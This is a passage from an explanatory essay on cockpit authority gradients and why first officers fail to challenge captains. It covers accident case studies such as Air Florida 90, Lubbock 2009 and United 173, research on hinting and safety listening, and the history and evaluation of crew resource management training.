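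Hyannis is also one of the 37 accidents in the 1994 study. The study's list of errors leaves out names, but one sequence fits this crash closely: the captain "failed to execute a go-around", and the first officer neither challenged the descent nor took control. If this is Hyannis, the study may have counted an unconscious captain's failure to go around as an unchallenged decision error.

### The comparison with Milgram

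The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, about two-thirds continued to the highest setting, although many were plainly distressed.

Eugen Tarnow, writing in an aviation education journal in 2000, argued that cockpit errors resemble the behaviour of Milgram's volunteers. He estimated that up to 20% of all aircraft accidents might be preventable if first officers monitored and challenged captains as well as possible. His case study, summarised in the psychology magazine Spiegeloog, was a December 1993 crash. The NTSB attributed the crash to the captain's flying and to the first officer's failure to monitor the descent properly and alert the captain.

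The NTSB's own counts give a figure close to 20%. The agency cited crew error in 42% of all 293 accidents. In 51% of the 37 it studied closely, a failure to monitor or challenge followed the last error that caused the accident, often when there was still a last chance to prevent it. Multiplying these percentages gives 22%. But this assumes that the 37 accidents are typical of all those involving crew error, that the first officer could have noticed the error in time, and that the captain would have listened. The result is an upper limit, so the "up to" in Tarnow's claim is important.

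Milgram's experiments make it less surprising that a competent adult would go along with someone in charge against their own judgement, but they are a weaker guide to the cockpit than they first appear. His volunteers were following direct orders in an unfamiliar laboratory. A first officer is a trained professional whose job includes objecting, whose own life is at risk, and who usually hasn't been ordered to keep quiet. Most importantly, the volunteers knew what they were doing because they could hear the other person protest, whereas a first officer may not have noticed the captain's error, in which case obedience can't explain their silence.

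### Did they notice?

The NTSB acknowledged that the records of the 70 failures in its study did not show whether crew members had missed the error or had seen it and said nothing. In some cases other evidence helps. Foushee also seems to describe the landing at 61 knots over the proper speed. He writes that the first officer evidently knew about the speed, but managed only "a sheepish comment" about a possible tailwind. For most of the other failures, there is no way to know whether anyone noticed the error.

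Pilots may miss errors more often than accident reports suggest. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) put eye-tracking glasses on 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. In just over six minutes, pilots flying by hand looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, for an average of 213 seconds. With the autopilot on, this fell to 48 seconds, and they looked more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilots also looked at the attitude indicator less, for 40 seconds instead of 59, so they did not make up for the flying pilots' reduced attention to it.

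So the two pilots tended to neglect the same instrument at the same time. An error there could get past both of them even if neither deferred to the other. Jarvis also objects to how investigators use the phrase "inadequate monitoring". They usually have no record of where the pilots were looking and know only that the crew missed something that later turned out to matter.

Asking pilots is one way round this, since they can remember times when they noticed something and kept it to themselves. In a survey of 249 British airline pilots, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, nearly 40% of first officers said they had failed to pass on safety concerns to their captains on more than one occasion. Their reasons included wanting to avoid conflict and deferring to the captain's experience and authority. (The survey is old. The Foundation's account dates it to 1992, but its reference is to a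 symposium in 1983.)

This survey is the most direct evidence that first officers knowingly stay silent, and that more than a few timid people do so, but it doesn't provide a rate. A first officer who had kept quiet twice in ten years would give the same answer as one who did it every week. We also don't know how many concerns those first officers did raise, or how many of the concerns were correct.

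### A captain known as a "guru"

One accident shows unusually well the difference between noticing an error, speaking up and being listened to, because both pilots survived and the first officer could explain what she had been thinking. The Flight Safety Foundation based its account on the NTSB's investigation.

Before dawn on 27 January 2009, an Empire Airlines ATR 42 cargo aircraft was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in icing conditions. The captain had 13,935 flying hours and long experience of ice, and colleagues called him a "guru". The first officer had 2,109 hours and very little experience of ice. She was flying, whereas in the accident statistics the captain is usually the one flying.

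The first officer called for the flaps. The left flaps extended only partly, and the right ones did not move. The captain noticed about 40 seconds later, at 1,400 feet. Both pilots had been trained to go around and consult a checklist if this happened, but neither called for it. The captain tried to fix the flaps himself without discussing a plan, while the first officer kept flying the approach. Neither watched the airspeed properly. As it fell, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the wings are close to losing lift, went off several times. Each activation was another reason to go around.

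The first officer asked the captain whether she should go around, and he dismissed the idea. At 700 feet he took the controls and continued the approach. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 2,050 feet per minute, roughly three times a normal rate, and an automated "pull up" warning sounded. The NTSB thought full power and an immediate go-around would probably still have saved the aircraft. It crashed short of the runway, seriously injuring the captain and slightly injuring the first officer.

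The NTSB attributed the first officer's failure to speak up to a steep authority gradient. Her statements to investigators support this, but they also show two kinds of deference. She said that asking whether to go around was her way of saying that she wanted to "without stepping on toes", which was tact towards a superior. When the captain refused, she assumed that he had a good reason and trusted him to be making the right decisions. That was a judgement about his expertise, and not a foolish one given the large gap in experience between them. Other captains said that she didn't seem to have trouble standing up for herself, although she asked a lot of questions about things she already knew how to do.

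Rank and expertise don't explain everything that went wrong. Both pilots had lost track of the airspeed, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. The first officer also had the controls until 700 feet and could have started the climb herself.

The first officer was still worried after the captain took over. She told investigators that she felt she should have called again for a go-around and did not know why she had said nothing.

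## Why do a junior pilot's warnings fail?

At Lubbock, the first officer wanted to go around but only asked whether she should, and the captain dismissed the idea. She may have put the warning too weakly, or the captain might have ignored it however she phrased it. Training junior pilots to speak plainly will achieve little if captains ignore plain speech. Cockpit recordings include examples of both failures, as well as many accidents that neither explains.

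### From command to hint

Linguists use "mitigate" to mean soften a request, usually to avoid giving offence. *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (Goguen, Linde and Murphy, 1986) measured this in the transcripts of eight airline accidents. It split the talk into 1,725 units, such as requests, reports and acknowledgements, and rated each on a four-step scale. "Close the window" counts as direct, "Would you close the window?" as slightly softened, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" as highly softened. The fourth step is for speech harsher than a plain order.

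Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than superiors softened theirs. The average gap was small. The published statistics for six of the transcripts imply a gap of about a fifth of one step, if both groups made similar numbers of requests. Everyone spoke more directly once the whole crew had recognised an emergency. So junior pilots can speak directly when everyone sees the danger, but their warnings are most useful earlier, while the captain still thinks all is well.

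Captains were also less likely to adopt a suggestion if it was softened, and crews were less likely to take up a new topic if it was introduced softly. The softening may not have caused these failures, because people tend to soften things they are unsure of, and a captain may have good reason to pass over a doubtful suggestion. The finding about suggestions also rests on only 62 cases. Goguen and colleagues chose accidents in which the crew's coordination had visibly broken down, so they couldn't count the hints that worked on ordinary flights.

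Ute Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* describes experiments that avoid some of these problems by putting many pilots in the same situation. Fischer and Judith Orasanu, a NASA researcher, gave 157 US airline pilots short written descriptions of eight incidents in which the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake or overlooked something. Captains read about first officers' errors, and first officers read about the same errors made by captains. They then wrote down exactly what they would say to put things right.

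In one incident, the aircraft is heading for a storm that shows on the weather radar. Fischer and Orasanu sorted the requests into six types, from most to least direct.

| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
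| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted, each three times as often as the other. Greater risk made first officers more direct. The three most direct types made up 24% of their requests in low-risk incidents and 47% in high-risk ones. But hints were still their most common choice when the risk was high, and they seem to have hinted even more if the captain's mistake was also embarrassing.

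Rank mattered more than gender to how directly pilots spoke. In a smaller comparison, female captains gave commands about as often as male captains with similar experience, and female first officers were about as indirect as male ones.

The descriptions told the pilots what was wrong and what they had to achieve, so a failure to notice the error can't explain the difference between captains and first officers. But the pilots wrote their answers without time pressure, and the experiment recorded only their opening words, so it doesn't show what a first officer would say after a captain had ignored a hint.

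In a follow-up, 63 pilots imagined making the mistakes themselves and rated how well each kind of request would work on them. Captains rated a first officer's hints and statements of crew obligation above commands. This seems to contradict the accident transcripts, in which softened suggestions did worse. Part of the reason is that the instructions defined an effective request as one that also kept a good atmosphere in the crew, which put blunt requests at a disadvantage.

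A warning can also be polite without being vague. Many of the hints that first officers wrote were precise, such as "I show you 15 kts slow". A captain who hears that knows what is wrong and has only one obvious remedy. But if the first officer says that a patch of weather "looks mean", the captain has to work out whether this is conversation or a request to turn. The crew obligation statement in the table is polite, but it also specifies what to do and when. Pilots in the follow-up rated requests more highly when they came with a reason, although they didn't find them any more or less direct. Tact probably does no harm as long as the captain can tell what the problem is.

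### Air Florida 90

People often illustrate hinting with the crash of Air Florida Flight 90, one of the eight accidents that Goguen and colleagues studied. On 13 January 1982, the Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in snow, with ice on its wings. It hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people, including four on the bridge.

The crew had not switched on the engines' anti-ice system. Snow and ice had probably blocked the probes that feed the power gauges, which seem to have shown normal take-off power when the engines were producing much less.

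The first officer talked about ice repeatedly while the aircraft queued for take-off. According to the NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982), he said his wing had "about a quarter to half an inch on it all the way". He later called de-icing "a losing battle" that gave a false feeling of security. Fischer and Orasanu also quote him suggesting that they check the tops of the wings again because they had been sitting there a while. The captain replied that they would get to go in a minute.

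On the scale above, the remarks about ice are hints, except the last, which is a "let's" suggestion and also failed. The first officer also undercut his own warnings by saying that the wingtips would "shuck all that other stuff" once the aircraft sped up. Earlier, when he read "anti-ice" from a checklist and the captain answered "off", he doesn't seem to have objected. He was clearly uneasy about the ice, but it's less clear that he thought they shouldn't take off.

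The first officer was flying, and as the engines sped up he said, "God, look at that thing, that don't seem right, does it?" A few seconds later he said it was not right. The captain answered, "Yes it is, there's eighty," meaning they had reached 80 knots. The first officer disagreed again, then said "maybe it is," and, when the captain called 120 knots, "I don't know." By then more than 20 seconds had passed since his first remark, and the aircraft was still below 138 knots, the highest speed from which the crew could plan to stop.

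The wording probably did contribute to the failure. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* reports that investigators thought "that thing" might have meant the slow acceleration, the quiet engines, the position of the thrust levers or some combination of them. The investigators were unsure even though they could replay the recording, so the captain may not have known either, especially since the power gauges seemed to show the right value.

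But the first officer told the captain plainly that something was wrong, and the captain contradicted him without asking what he meant. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the captain's failure to stop the take-off early on, "when his attention was called to anomalous engine instrument readings".

Inexperience also contributed, since neither pilot had flown jets much in winter. The first officer could see that something was odd but couldn't say what, so he had little to say in reply when the captain sounded sure. If he had known that a blocked probe makes the gauge read too high, he could have named the fault and called for a stop.

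### Reasons to stay silent

The Air Florida first officer did speak up, but others say nothing. Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew, who reported staying silent in about half of the situations where they could have raised a safety concern. First officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew) stayed silent most often, and captains least. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure.

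Captains stay silent too, and much of this silence is an attempt to get along with colleagues. The survey relies on people's memories of their own behaviour, which may be unreliable, but its estimate is close to one from wider research on speaking up, in which people raise about 44% of their concerns.

Deference can also be reasonable. A captain usually knows more than a first officer, so when they disagree, the first officer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the captain is right on 95% of yes-or-no judgements and the first officer on 85%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 18 or 19 of every 100 judgements, and the captain will be right on about 14 of those, so a first officer who defers when they disagree will be correct about 77% of the time.

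This is a good reason to believe the captain, but a poor reason to keep quiet. In the same example, the first officer is right in 23% of the disagreements. That is easily enough to justify speaking up, because an unnecessary go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while continuing a bad approach can destroy the aircraft. And if the first officer always gives way, the two pilots together are right exactly as often as the captain alone.

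The argument for deference also assumes that the captain has considered the problem. If the captain hasn't noticed that the airspeed is falling, the first officer has no opinion to defer to, and the captain may just need to be told. The captain's experience also has to be relevant to the problem. The captain at Lubbock knew far more about ice than his first officer, but the Air Florida captain had little experience of winter flying.

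The same numbers imply that if this first officer raised every disagreement, the captain would be right about three times in four. A captain could learn from this to dismiss objections, including the valid ones.

### What 172 transcripts show

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined how often crews speak up in real accidents and how others respond. The study used 172 transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018, containing 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Research assistants marked every turn in which someone pointed out a possible danger or expressed concern. They counted routine procedures, such as reading a checklist, only when someone raised a problem.

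The assistants then read the next three turns and scored the response 2 if someone acted immediately, 1 if someone agreed, 0 if nobody responded, and −1 if someone disagreed or responded negatively.

A crew member raised a concern in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was the bombing of Air India 182. On average, about 14% of the crew's turns contained a concern. Silence in the cockpit is therefore rarely the reason an aircraft crashes, though it is a common explanation, at least among accidents with published transcripts.

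But this finding doesn't show that first officers usually speak up. It includes concerns raised by captains, and a single concern about anything was enough for an accident to count. In one military crash, the co-pilot warned, "lot of birds here". The captain agreed, but the crew had too little time to react, and 24 people died. A crew can also talk about the weather and still let a bad approach continue, so this result is compatible with the NTSB's finding that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge an error in most of the accidents it studied.

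Like the NTSB's accident records, the transcripts can't show whether a silent first officer was worried. Noort (2020), in *The behavioural nature of safety voice*, studied silence in the laboratory, where researchers can find out both whether people were concerned and whether they spoke. But most of those experiments presumably had less at stake than a failing aircraft, and Noort and colleagues expected people to speak up more in mortal danger.

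Deciding what counts as a concern is also hard. In one accident, the assistants counted "I don't guess you'll be able to get much of a run-up" as a concern. Noort and colleagues checked the coding by comparing two coders' judgements on just two transcripts, containing 291 turns. Agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They call this good, but it is modest for a study that depends on recognising concerns, and they acknowledge that agreement might differ across the full set.

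### When captains don't respond

The average response to a concern scored 0.89, just below the score for verbal agreement. In 82 accidents, or about half, the crew responded well to every concern. In 33 accidents, someone responded poorly more than once, and in the worst case 33 times.

Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened to junior members less than to captains. This would be direct evidence that rank affects listening, but the published statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives an F-statistic of 1.345 and a p-value of 0.002, but an F-statistic that small would give a p-value of about 0.25, which is far from significant. One of the numbers may be a misprint. Until someone corrects the statistics or repeats the analysis, the finding is plausible but not well established.

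Junior crew members spoke up less in accidents where listening was worse. The relationship was weak, accounting for 4 or 5% of the variation between accidents. Noort and colleagues averaged the responses over each transcript, so the result doesn't show that silence followed bad responses.

Individual cases are better evidence that a plain warning can fail. On Kalitta 808, a cargo flight, the flight engineer warned twice that the airspeed was low, and the second warning included the command "keep your airspeed up". The captain was looking for a strobe light to help him locate the runway, and asked where the strobe was. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

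Goguen and colleagues quote a similar exchange from United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978. The captain asked for a weight calculation that assumed another 15 minutes in the air. The flight engineer answered, "Not enough," and added, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." Someone replied, "Right." The warning was specific and nobody disputed it, but the captain did not land in time.

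In both examples, the captain was absorbed in another problem. People concentrating hard on one thing often fail to take in something else, so arrogance isn't needed to explain why the warnings failed. In other cases, the warning was vague and the captain also listened poorly. On TWA 514, which crashed after flying too low, the first officer complained, "I hate the altitude jumping around." The captain was looking for the ground and didn't acknowledge it. He might have taken in a clearer warning, or the same warning if he had been less preoccupied.

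Neither explanation easily accounts for the 82 accidents in which every response was favourable. In some, speaking up earlier or more clearly might have helped. In others, the crew understood the danger but couldn't remove it. When ice damaged the engines of SAS 751, for example, the first officer said plainly that they needed to go back, but the crew had no way to fix the engines. Agreeing with a warning also doesn't necessarily mean taking it in, as the "Right" at Portland shows.

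### Does good listening mean agreeing?

The scoring in the 2021 study is flawed because a captain who gave a good reason for rejecting a suggestion scored −1, which is worse than the 0 for ignoring it. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, replaced this scale with six kinds of response. A listener can do what the speaker wants, decline to do it, ask a question, add information, dismiss the concern, or only appear to accept it, which they call token listening. They regard a reasoned refusal as good listening because the listener has engaged with the concern.

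Their example of a good refusal comes from US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009. After birds struck the aircraft, an air traffic controller offered the captain a runway. The captain said the plane couldn't reach it and might end up in the Hudson River. He landed on the river, and everyone survived. Their purest example of token listening is a 1962 flight whose crew repeated an instruction to descend, didn't descend, and hit another aircraft.

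Under this scheme, the Air Florida captain's "Yes it is" looks like a dismissal. The scheme also helps show how a listener can clarify a vague warning. If the captain had asked "What isn't right?", that would have counted as engagement and made the first officer say what he was looking at.

Coders also agreed with each other more often when they used the new categories. They scored 0.80 to 0.87 on the same kind of measure that gave 0.62 in 2021, and they tested the scheme on far more transcripts. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the 2021 coders decided whether a turn contained a concern at all, while the later coders classified responses.

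In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) studied near misses as well as crashes, so their material includes some warnings that worked. From 45 transcripts, they concluded that engaging with a concern helps a crew build a shared and accurate picture of the danger. Pandolfo tested this on 412 incidents in a doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025). Good listening helped crews recover their understanding of what was happening, and incidents were less severe when they did.

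That is better evidence than a sample of accidents alone, but the difficulty of the emergency may explain some of the link between good listening and milder outcomes. Crews with a manageable problem have more time to listen and are also more likely to survive.

*Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews earlier research and finds that it usually explained poor listening by the listener's motives. The paper gives more weight to the situation, and includes the clarity of the warning among the things that affect how people respond. If this is right, hinting and poor listening make each other worse, because a vague warning is harder to act on, and a captain who brushes warnings aside will probably hear vaguer ones in future, or none.

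### Before and after training

Noort and colleagues also looked for changes after about 1981, when airlines began to introduce crew resource management. Concerns made up a smaller share of what crews said in later accidents, although the researchers had expected crews to speak up more. Responses to those concerns became more favourable.

Crews could have given fewer warnings after the training because a captain who listens the first time doesn't need to hear the same warning four times. The training could also have made warnings more effective, so that more of the flights on which crews spoke up landed safely and stayed out of the accident sample. It may instead have made people less willing to speak, but that explanation is weaker.

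The improvement in listening is uncertain too. The paper again reports a very small p-value with an F-statistic, 1.685, that would normally give a p-value of about 0.2. The start date for the training is also approximate, because airlines began it at different times. These transcripts are therefore weak evidence of whether the training worked. Studies that compare trained and untrained crews test this better.

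The changes were clearest among airlines from countries where superiors and subordinates relate to each other relatively equally, so national culture may affect what happens in a cockpit.

### National culture and Korean Air

Power distance is the extent to which people accept unequal power as normal or legitimate. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, gave countries scores for it, based originally on surveys of IBM employees. Higher scores mean greater acceptance of hierarchy. The home countries of the airlines in the 172 accidents had scores from 11 to 104.

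In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised the idea that power distance causes plane crashes. He discussed Korean Air, which had a very poor safety record in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that Korean norms of respect led first officers and flight engineers to hint when they should have corrected the captain, and that the airline became much safer after it retrained its crews and required them to use English. His main example was Flight 801, which hit a hill on Guam in 1997 while approaching the airport at night in rain.

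The Guam crash gives the argument some support. The NTSB blamed the captain's handling of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor and cross-check it. But it also listed the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing factors. The first officer called for a missed approach in plain words about six seconds before the impact, and the captain agreed within a few seconds. The call came too late, but we can't tell from the transcript whether deference had delayed it.

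Korean Air changed its training, management and procedures over the same period as it switched to English, so it is unclear how much the switch contributed to its improved safety record. Its recovery still shows that an airline can become much safer without waiting for its country's culture to change, which was part of Gladwell's point.

Pilots outside Korea also hint. Gladwell's discussion of hinting drew on Fischer and Orasanu's work with American pilots and on the crash of Air Florida 90, which had an American crew.

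Enomoto and Geisler (2017) compared accidents across countries, and Noort and colleagues cite their study as evidence that accidents are more common where power distance is higher. But the comparison did not include what crews said to one another, so silence in the cockpit is only a possible explanation. Poorer countries also tend to have higher power-distance scores, and may have older aircraft and worse-equipped airports. These influences are difficult to separate when there are only a few dozen countries and crashes are rare.

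The transcripts allow a more direct test because they record what people said. Noort and colleagues found that junior crew members raised fewer concerns when their airline came from a country with higher power distance. When a country scored 50 points higher, about half the scale, the odds that a junior member voiced a concern in any given speaking turn were about a third lower. Captains in those countries raised more concerns, which would fit with people there seeing safety as the captain's responsibility.

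However, power distance had no detectable effect on how well crews listened to their junior members. If this is right, hierarchical norms make junior pilots speak less but don't make captains worse at responding when juniors do speak.

These results have several limitations. Noort and colleagues did not know the pilots' nationalities, so they used the country where the airline was registered, although many airlines employ foreign pilots. They also excluded transcripts unavailable in English, and translation may have changed how forceful a remark sounded. A national average describes individual pilots poorly in any case, because people within a country differ a great deal.

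Fischer and Orasanu repeated their written experiment with 376 pilots from three European countries, and the results fit the theory even less well. Earlier surveys of pilots' attitudes had found that European crews were more hierarchical than American ones, so the researchers expected European first officers to be less direct with their captains. Instead, the European first officers gave more commands than their American counterparts, and the European captains gave more hints.

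Fischer and Orasanu suggested that the surveys had measured whether crew members thought they should question a captain, while their own experiment had measured what crew members would say. A pilot who strongly approves of questioning captains may still do it by hinting.

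## Did crew resource management training change this?

Crew resource management (CRM) training probably makes crews work together better, at least for a while, but nobody has shown how much it has reduced accidents. It hasn't ended silence in the cockpit. Airlines had been running CRM courses for about thirty years when crew members told Bienefeld and Grote how often they still kept quiet.

### The fuel at Portland

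The accident most closely tied to the start of CRM is United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in December 1978. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), part of the landing gear fell into place with a thump as the DC-8 approached, and the cockpit lights did not confirm that it had locked. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the cabin for a rough landing. The engines then stopped one after another, and the aircraft crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

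All three men in the cockpit knew roughly how much fuel they had. When the first officer asked the flight engineer and then the captain, both said 5,000 pounds. The captain soon said he wanted another 15 minutes and expected to land with 3,000 or 4,000 pounds. The aircraft was burning 220 pounds a minute by the NTSB's figures, so 15 minutes would leave about 1,700 pounds. The flight engineer warned him that this would run them low, but nobody said how many minutes the fuel would last.

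Later the flight engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it", meaning 3,000 pounds, or about 14 minutes of flying. The captain replied with instructions about the fuel pumps for touchdown. When the first officer finally told him they were going to lose an engine, the captain twice asked why.

The NTSB blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel and not responding properly to what his crew told him. It also criticised the other two crew members, who either did not grasp how serious the fuel state was or did not get their concern across, though investigators could not tell which. United's manual already required crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practices, so a written duty to speak up had not been enough.

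The NTSB therefore asked for training in "participative management" for captains and "assertiveness training" for everyone else in the cockpit. It asked only that government inspectors urge airlines to provide this training. The FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*, which reproduces the letters between the two agencies, records that the FAA sent its inspectors a bulletin in November 1979 and that the NTSB considered the matter closed.

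### From captains' personalities to crews' errors

At a NASA workshop for airlines the same year, researchers argued that most of the human error in air crashes consisted of failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. They discussed a study in which experienced Boeing 747 crews flew a demanding flight in a simulator. Helmreich, a psychologist who studied CRM for decades, writes in a magazine history of the subject that crews who used everyone's knowledge did well, while those who communicated poorly made many errors, including miscalculating the landing weight by 100,000 pounds.

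Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, call United's 1981 course the first comprehensive programme in the United States. Other airlines had started earlier. Sellards, in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, dates USAir's programme to 1979, and in the late 1970s KLM built a human-factors course on Elwyn Edwards's work.

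United adapted its course from a seminar for corporate managers. Pilots diagnosed their own management style, and the course tried to correct domineering captains and timid juniors. Many early courses also used exercises unrelated to flying, such as ranking the supplies that a party stranded on the moon would need. Some pilots called the training "charm school" and thought the airline was trying to manipulate their personalities.

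In the mid-1980s airlines shifted the focus of the training from individual style to teamwork, and "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management" (CRM). Courses now covered briefings, stress and decision-making in flight. During the 1990s airlines extended CRM to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics, and built it into technical training. Helmreich and colleagues worried that pilots were forgetting the purpose of CRM. When asked what it was, crews typically described it as training to help them work together better and did not mention preventing errors.

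They responded by presenting CRM as a way to manage error. On this view, everyone makes mistakes, so a crew needs ways to avoid them, catch them before they take effect and limit the damage from the rest. Suppose a pilot is about to enter a wrong position in the navigation computer, and the error would steer the aircraft towards a mountain. A careful briefing might prevent the mistake, a cross-check might catch it before anyone activates the entry, and monitoring the aircraft's position might reveal it before impact.

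This change of emphasis could make a challenge easier to accept. Courses about authoritarian captains give captains a reputation to defend, but a captain who accepts that all pilots make errors can treat a correction as routine. That was the hope in 1999, but Helmreich and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet tested it.

In countries where people accept strong hierarchy, telling junior pilots to question their captains, as the early courses did, could also have little effect, and some airlines rewrote the material to suit local norms. Pilots from more hierarchical cultures were also more likely to use cockpit automation without questioning it, which suggests that deference to superiors and deference to machines may be related. But these are differences between national groups, so they don't show that the same individuals defer to both.

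### What crews learn to do

CRM courses vary, but most teach a few techniques that bear directly on challenging a captain.

The captain starts with a briefing that invites challenge. A general "speak up if you see anything" is easy to forget, but a captain can be more specific: "I haven't flown into this airport for a year. If I'm not stable at 1,000 feet, call it and I'll go around." The first officer then knows what to watch for, and that the captain has agreed in advance not to take the call as an insult. A sarcastic reply to the first callout would presumably undo most of this.

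First officers learn to escalate in steps. Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed a widely taught sequence called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning. At Portland it might have gone like this:

| Step | What the first officer might have said |
|---|---|
| Probe | "How many minutes of fuel do we have?" |
| Alert | "Captain, at this rate the tanks will be empty in about 20 minutes." |
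| Challenge | "If we don't turn in now, we may not reach the runway." |
| Emergency warning | "We must turn for the airport immediately." |

The actual crew asked about the fuel quantity several times but never got far beyond the first two steps. A sequence like this lets a junior pilot begin politely, as most prefer to, but makes it harder to stop there. The captain can also tell how worried the first officer is, because both have learned the same steps.

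Under the two-challenge rule, the first officer takes control as a last resort if the captain doesn't answer two challenges. The rule suits a captain who has fainted or stopped paying attention, but doesn't clearly cover one who answers confidently and is wrong. The captains at Portland and on Air Florida 90 both replied to their crews. Some versions of the rule therefore count an inadequate answer as no answer, so the first officer must judge whether an answer is adequate.

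Crews practise all this in simulators through line-oriented flight training. A crew flies a whole trip, something goes wrong along the way, and an instructor discusses it with them afterwards, without passing or failing anyone. The exercise works best if the problem is a surprise, but that is hard to arrange when an airline has only a few scenarios. *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990) reports early data in which about 20% of participants already knew something about their scenario, and a third of those said that this made the training less valuable.

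### Sioux City, 1989

People who defend CRM usually point to United Airlines Flight 232. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes how Captain Al Haynes found he could still turn the aircraft a little by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines.

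Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor, was travelling in first class and offered to help. Haynes invited him to the cockpit at once, sent him back to look at the wings, and then gave him the throttles so that the two pilots could concentrate on the other controls. The flight engineer, who had only 33 hours on the DC-10, talked to the airline's maintenance experts and later went to inspect the tail. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft hit the runway and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

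In his talk *The Crash of United Flight 232*, Haynes (1991) put their survival down to luck, communications, preparation, execution and cooperation. The luck included daylight, calm weather and flat land below. The local hospitals were changing shifts and so had twice the usual staff, and 285 National Guard members were on duty at the airport. Haynes also said later attempts to repeat the landing had failed.

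CRM trains captains to accept help, as Haynes did when he handed the throttles to a passenger, and United had been teaching it for eight years. But the case is little evidence of whether junior pilots will challenge a captain's mistake, because everyone could see that the aircraft was crippled and Haynes had no mistaken plan for anyone to oppose. We also can't tell from a single flight what the same people would have done without the training.

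### Procedures that need less nerve

Crew resource management training relies on a first officer having the courage to speak up under pressure. Airlines have also changed their procedures so that a junior pilot needs less courage to stop a bad approach. The most common example is fixed limits on speed and descent, which let the first officer report a number instead of criticising the captain's flying.

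Many airlines also have a rule that either pilot may call "go around", and the pilot flying must then climb away and leave any discussion for later. This means the first officer doesn't have to persuade the captain. At Lubbock in 2009, the first officer asked whether she should go around and the captain said no. Under this rule, a call from her would have settled the matter. The rule lets the junior pilot overrule the captain only to go around, which is nearly always the safer option.

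In a monitored approach, which British Airways is known for using, the first officer flies the aircraft down through cloud while the captain monitors. If the captain sees the runway in time, the captain takes control and lands. If the captain says nothing by the minimum height, the first officer breaks off the approach and climbs, whereas on an ordinary approach the monitoring pilot's silence can lead to a landing. Because the captain does the checking, most challenges also go from the senior pilot to the junior one.

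The main argument for monitored approaches is that the captain is the pilot flying in a disproportionate share of accidents. The procedure should help whether the cause is deference to the captain or the captain's workload. Its drawback is that one pilot hands control to the other close to the ground.

The Flight Safety Foundation, in a project that reported in 2017, estimated that crews go around from only about 3% of the approaches that break go-around limits. Most of the others land without trouble, partly because airlines set the limits cautiously. So the figure doesn't mean that first officers let 97% of dangerous approaches pass, and many of them may have agreed with the captain that the landing would be fine. But every safe landing from an approach outside the limits makes the limits look more optional, and a first officer who insists on them is asking for something that colleagues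 rarely do.

CRM courses also tell pilots to verify and acknowledge each other's entries in the navigation computer, but Helmreich and colleagues reported that a significant percentage of pilots observed on ordinary flights did not follow such advice. Airlines can at least use flight-recorder data to find approaches that broke the limits, and ask the crews about them, without relying on either pilot to report the other.

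### Does the training work?

Researchers usually sort the evidence into four levels: whether people liked the training, whether it changed their knowledge and attitudes, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the organisation became safer. The results get weaker from the first level to the last.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 studies. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined the US Navy's training, which had been running since the late 1980s. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies of similar courses in acute hospital care.

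| Level | O'Connor and colleagues, 2008 | O'Connor and colleagues, 2012 (US Navy) | O'Dea and colleagues, 2014 (hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions, out of 5 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.25 |
| Attitudes | Large effect | Favourable, but no untrained group | Small effect (0.22) |
| Knowledge | Medium effect | 73% correct on a test, but no untrained group | Large effect (1.05) |
| Behaviour | Large effect | Not measured | Large effect (1.25) |
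| Safety | Not analysed | No significant change in mishap rates | Too little evidence |

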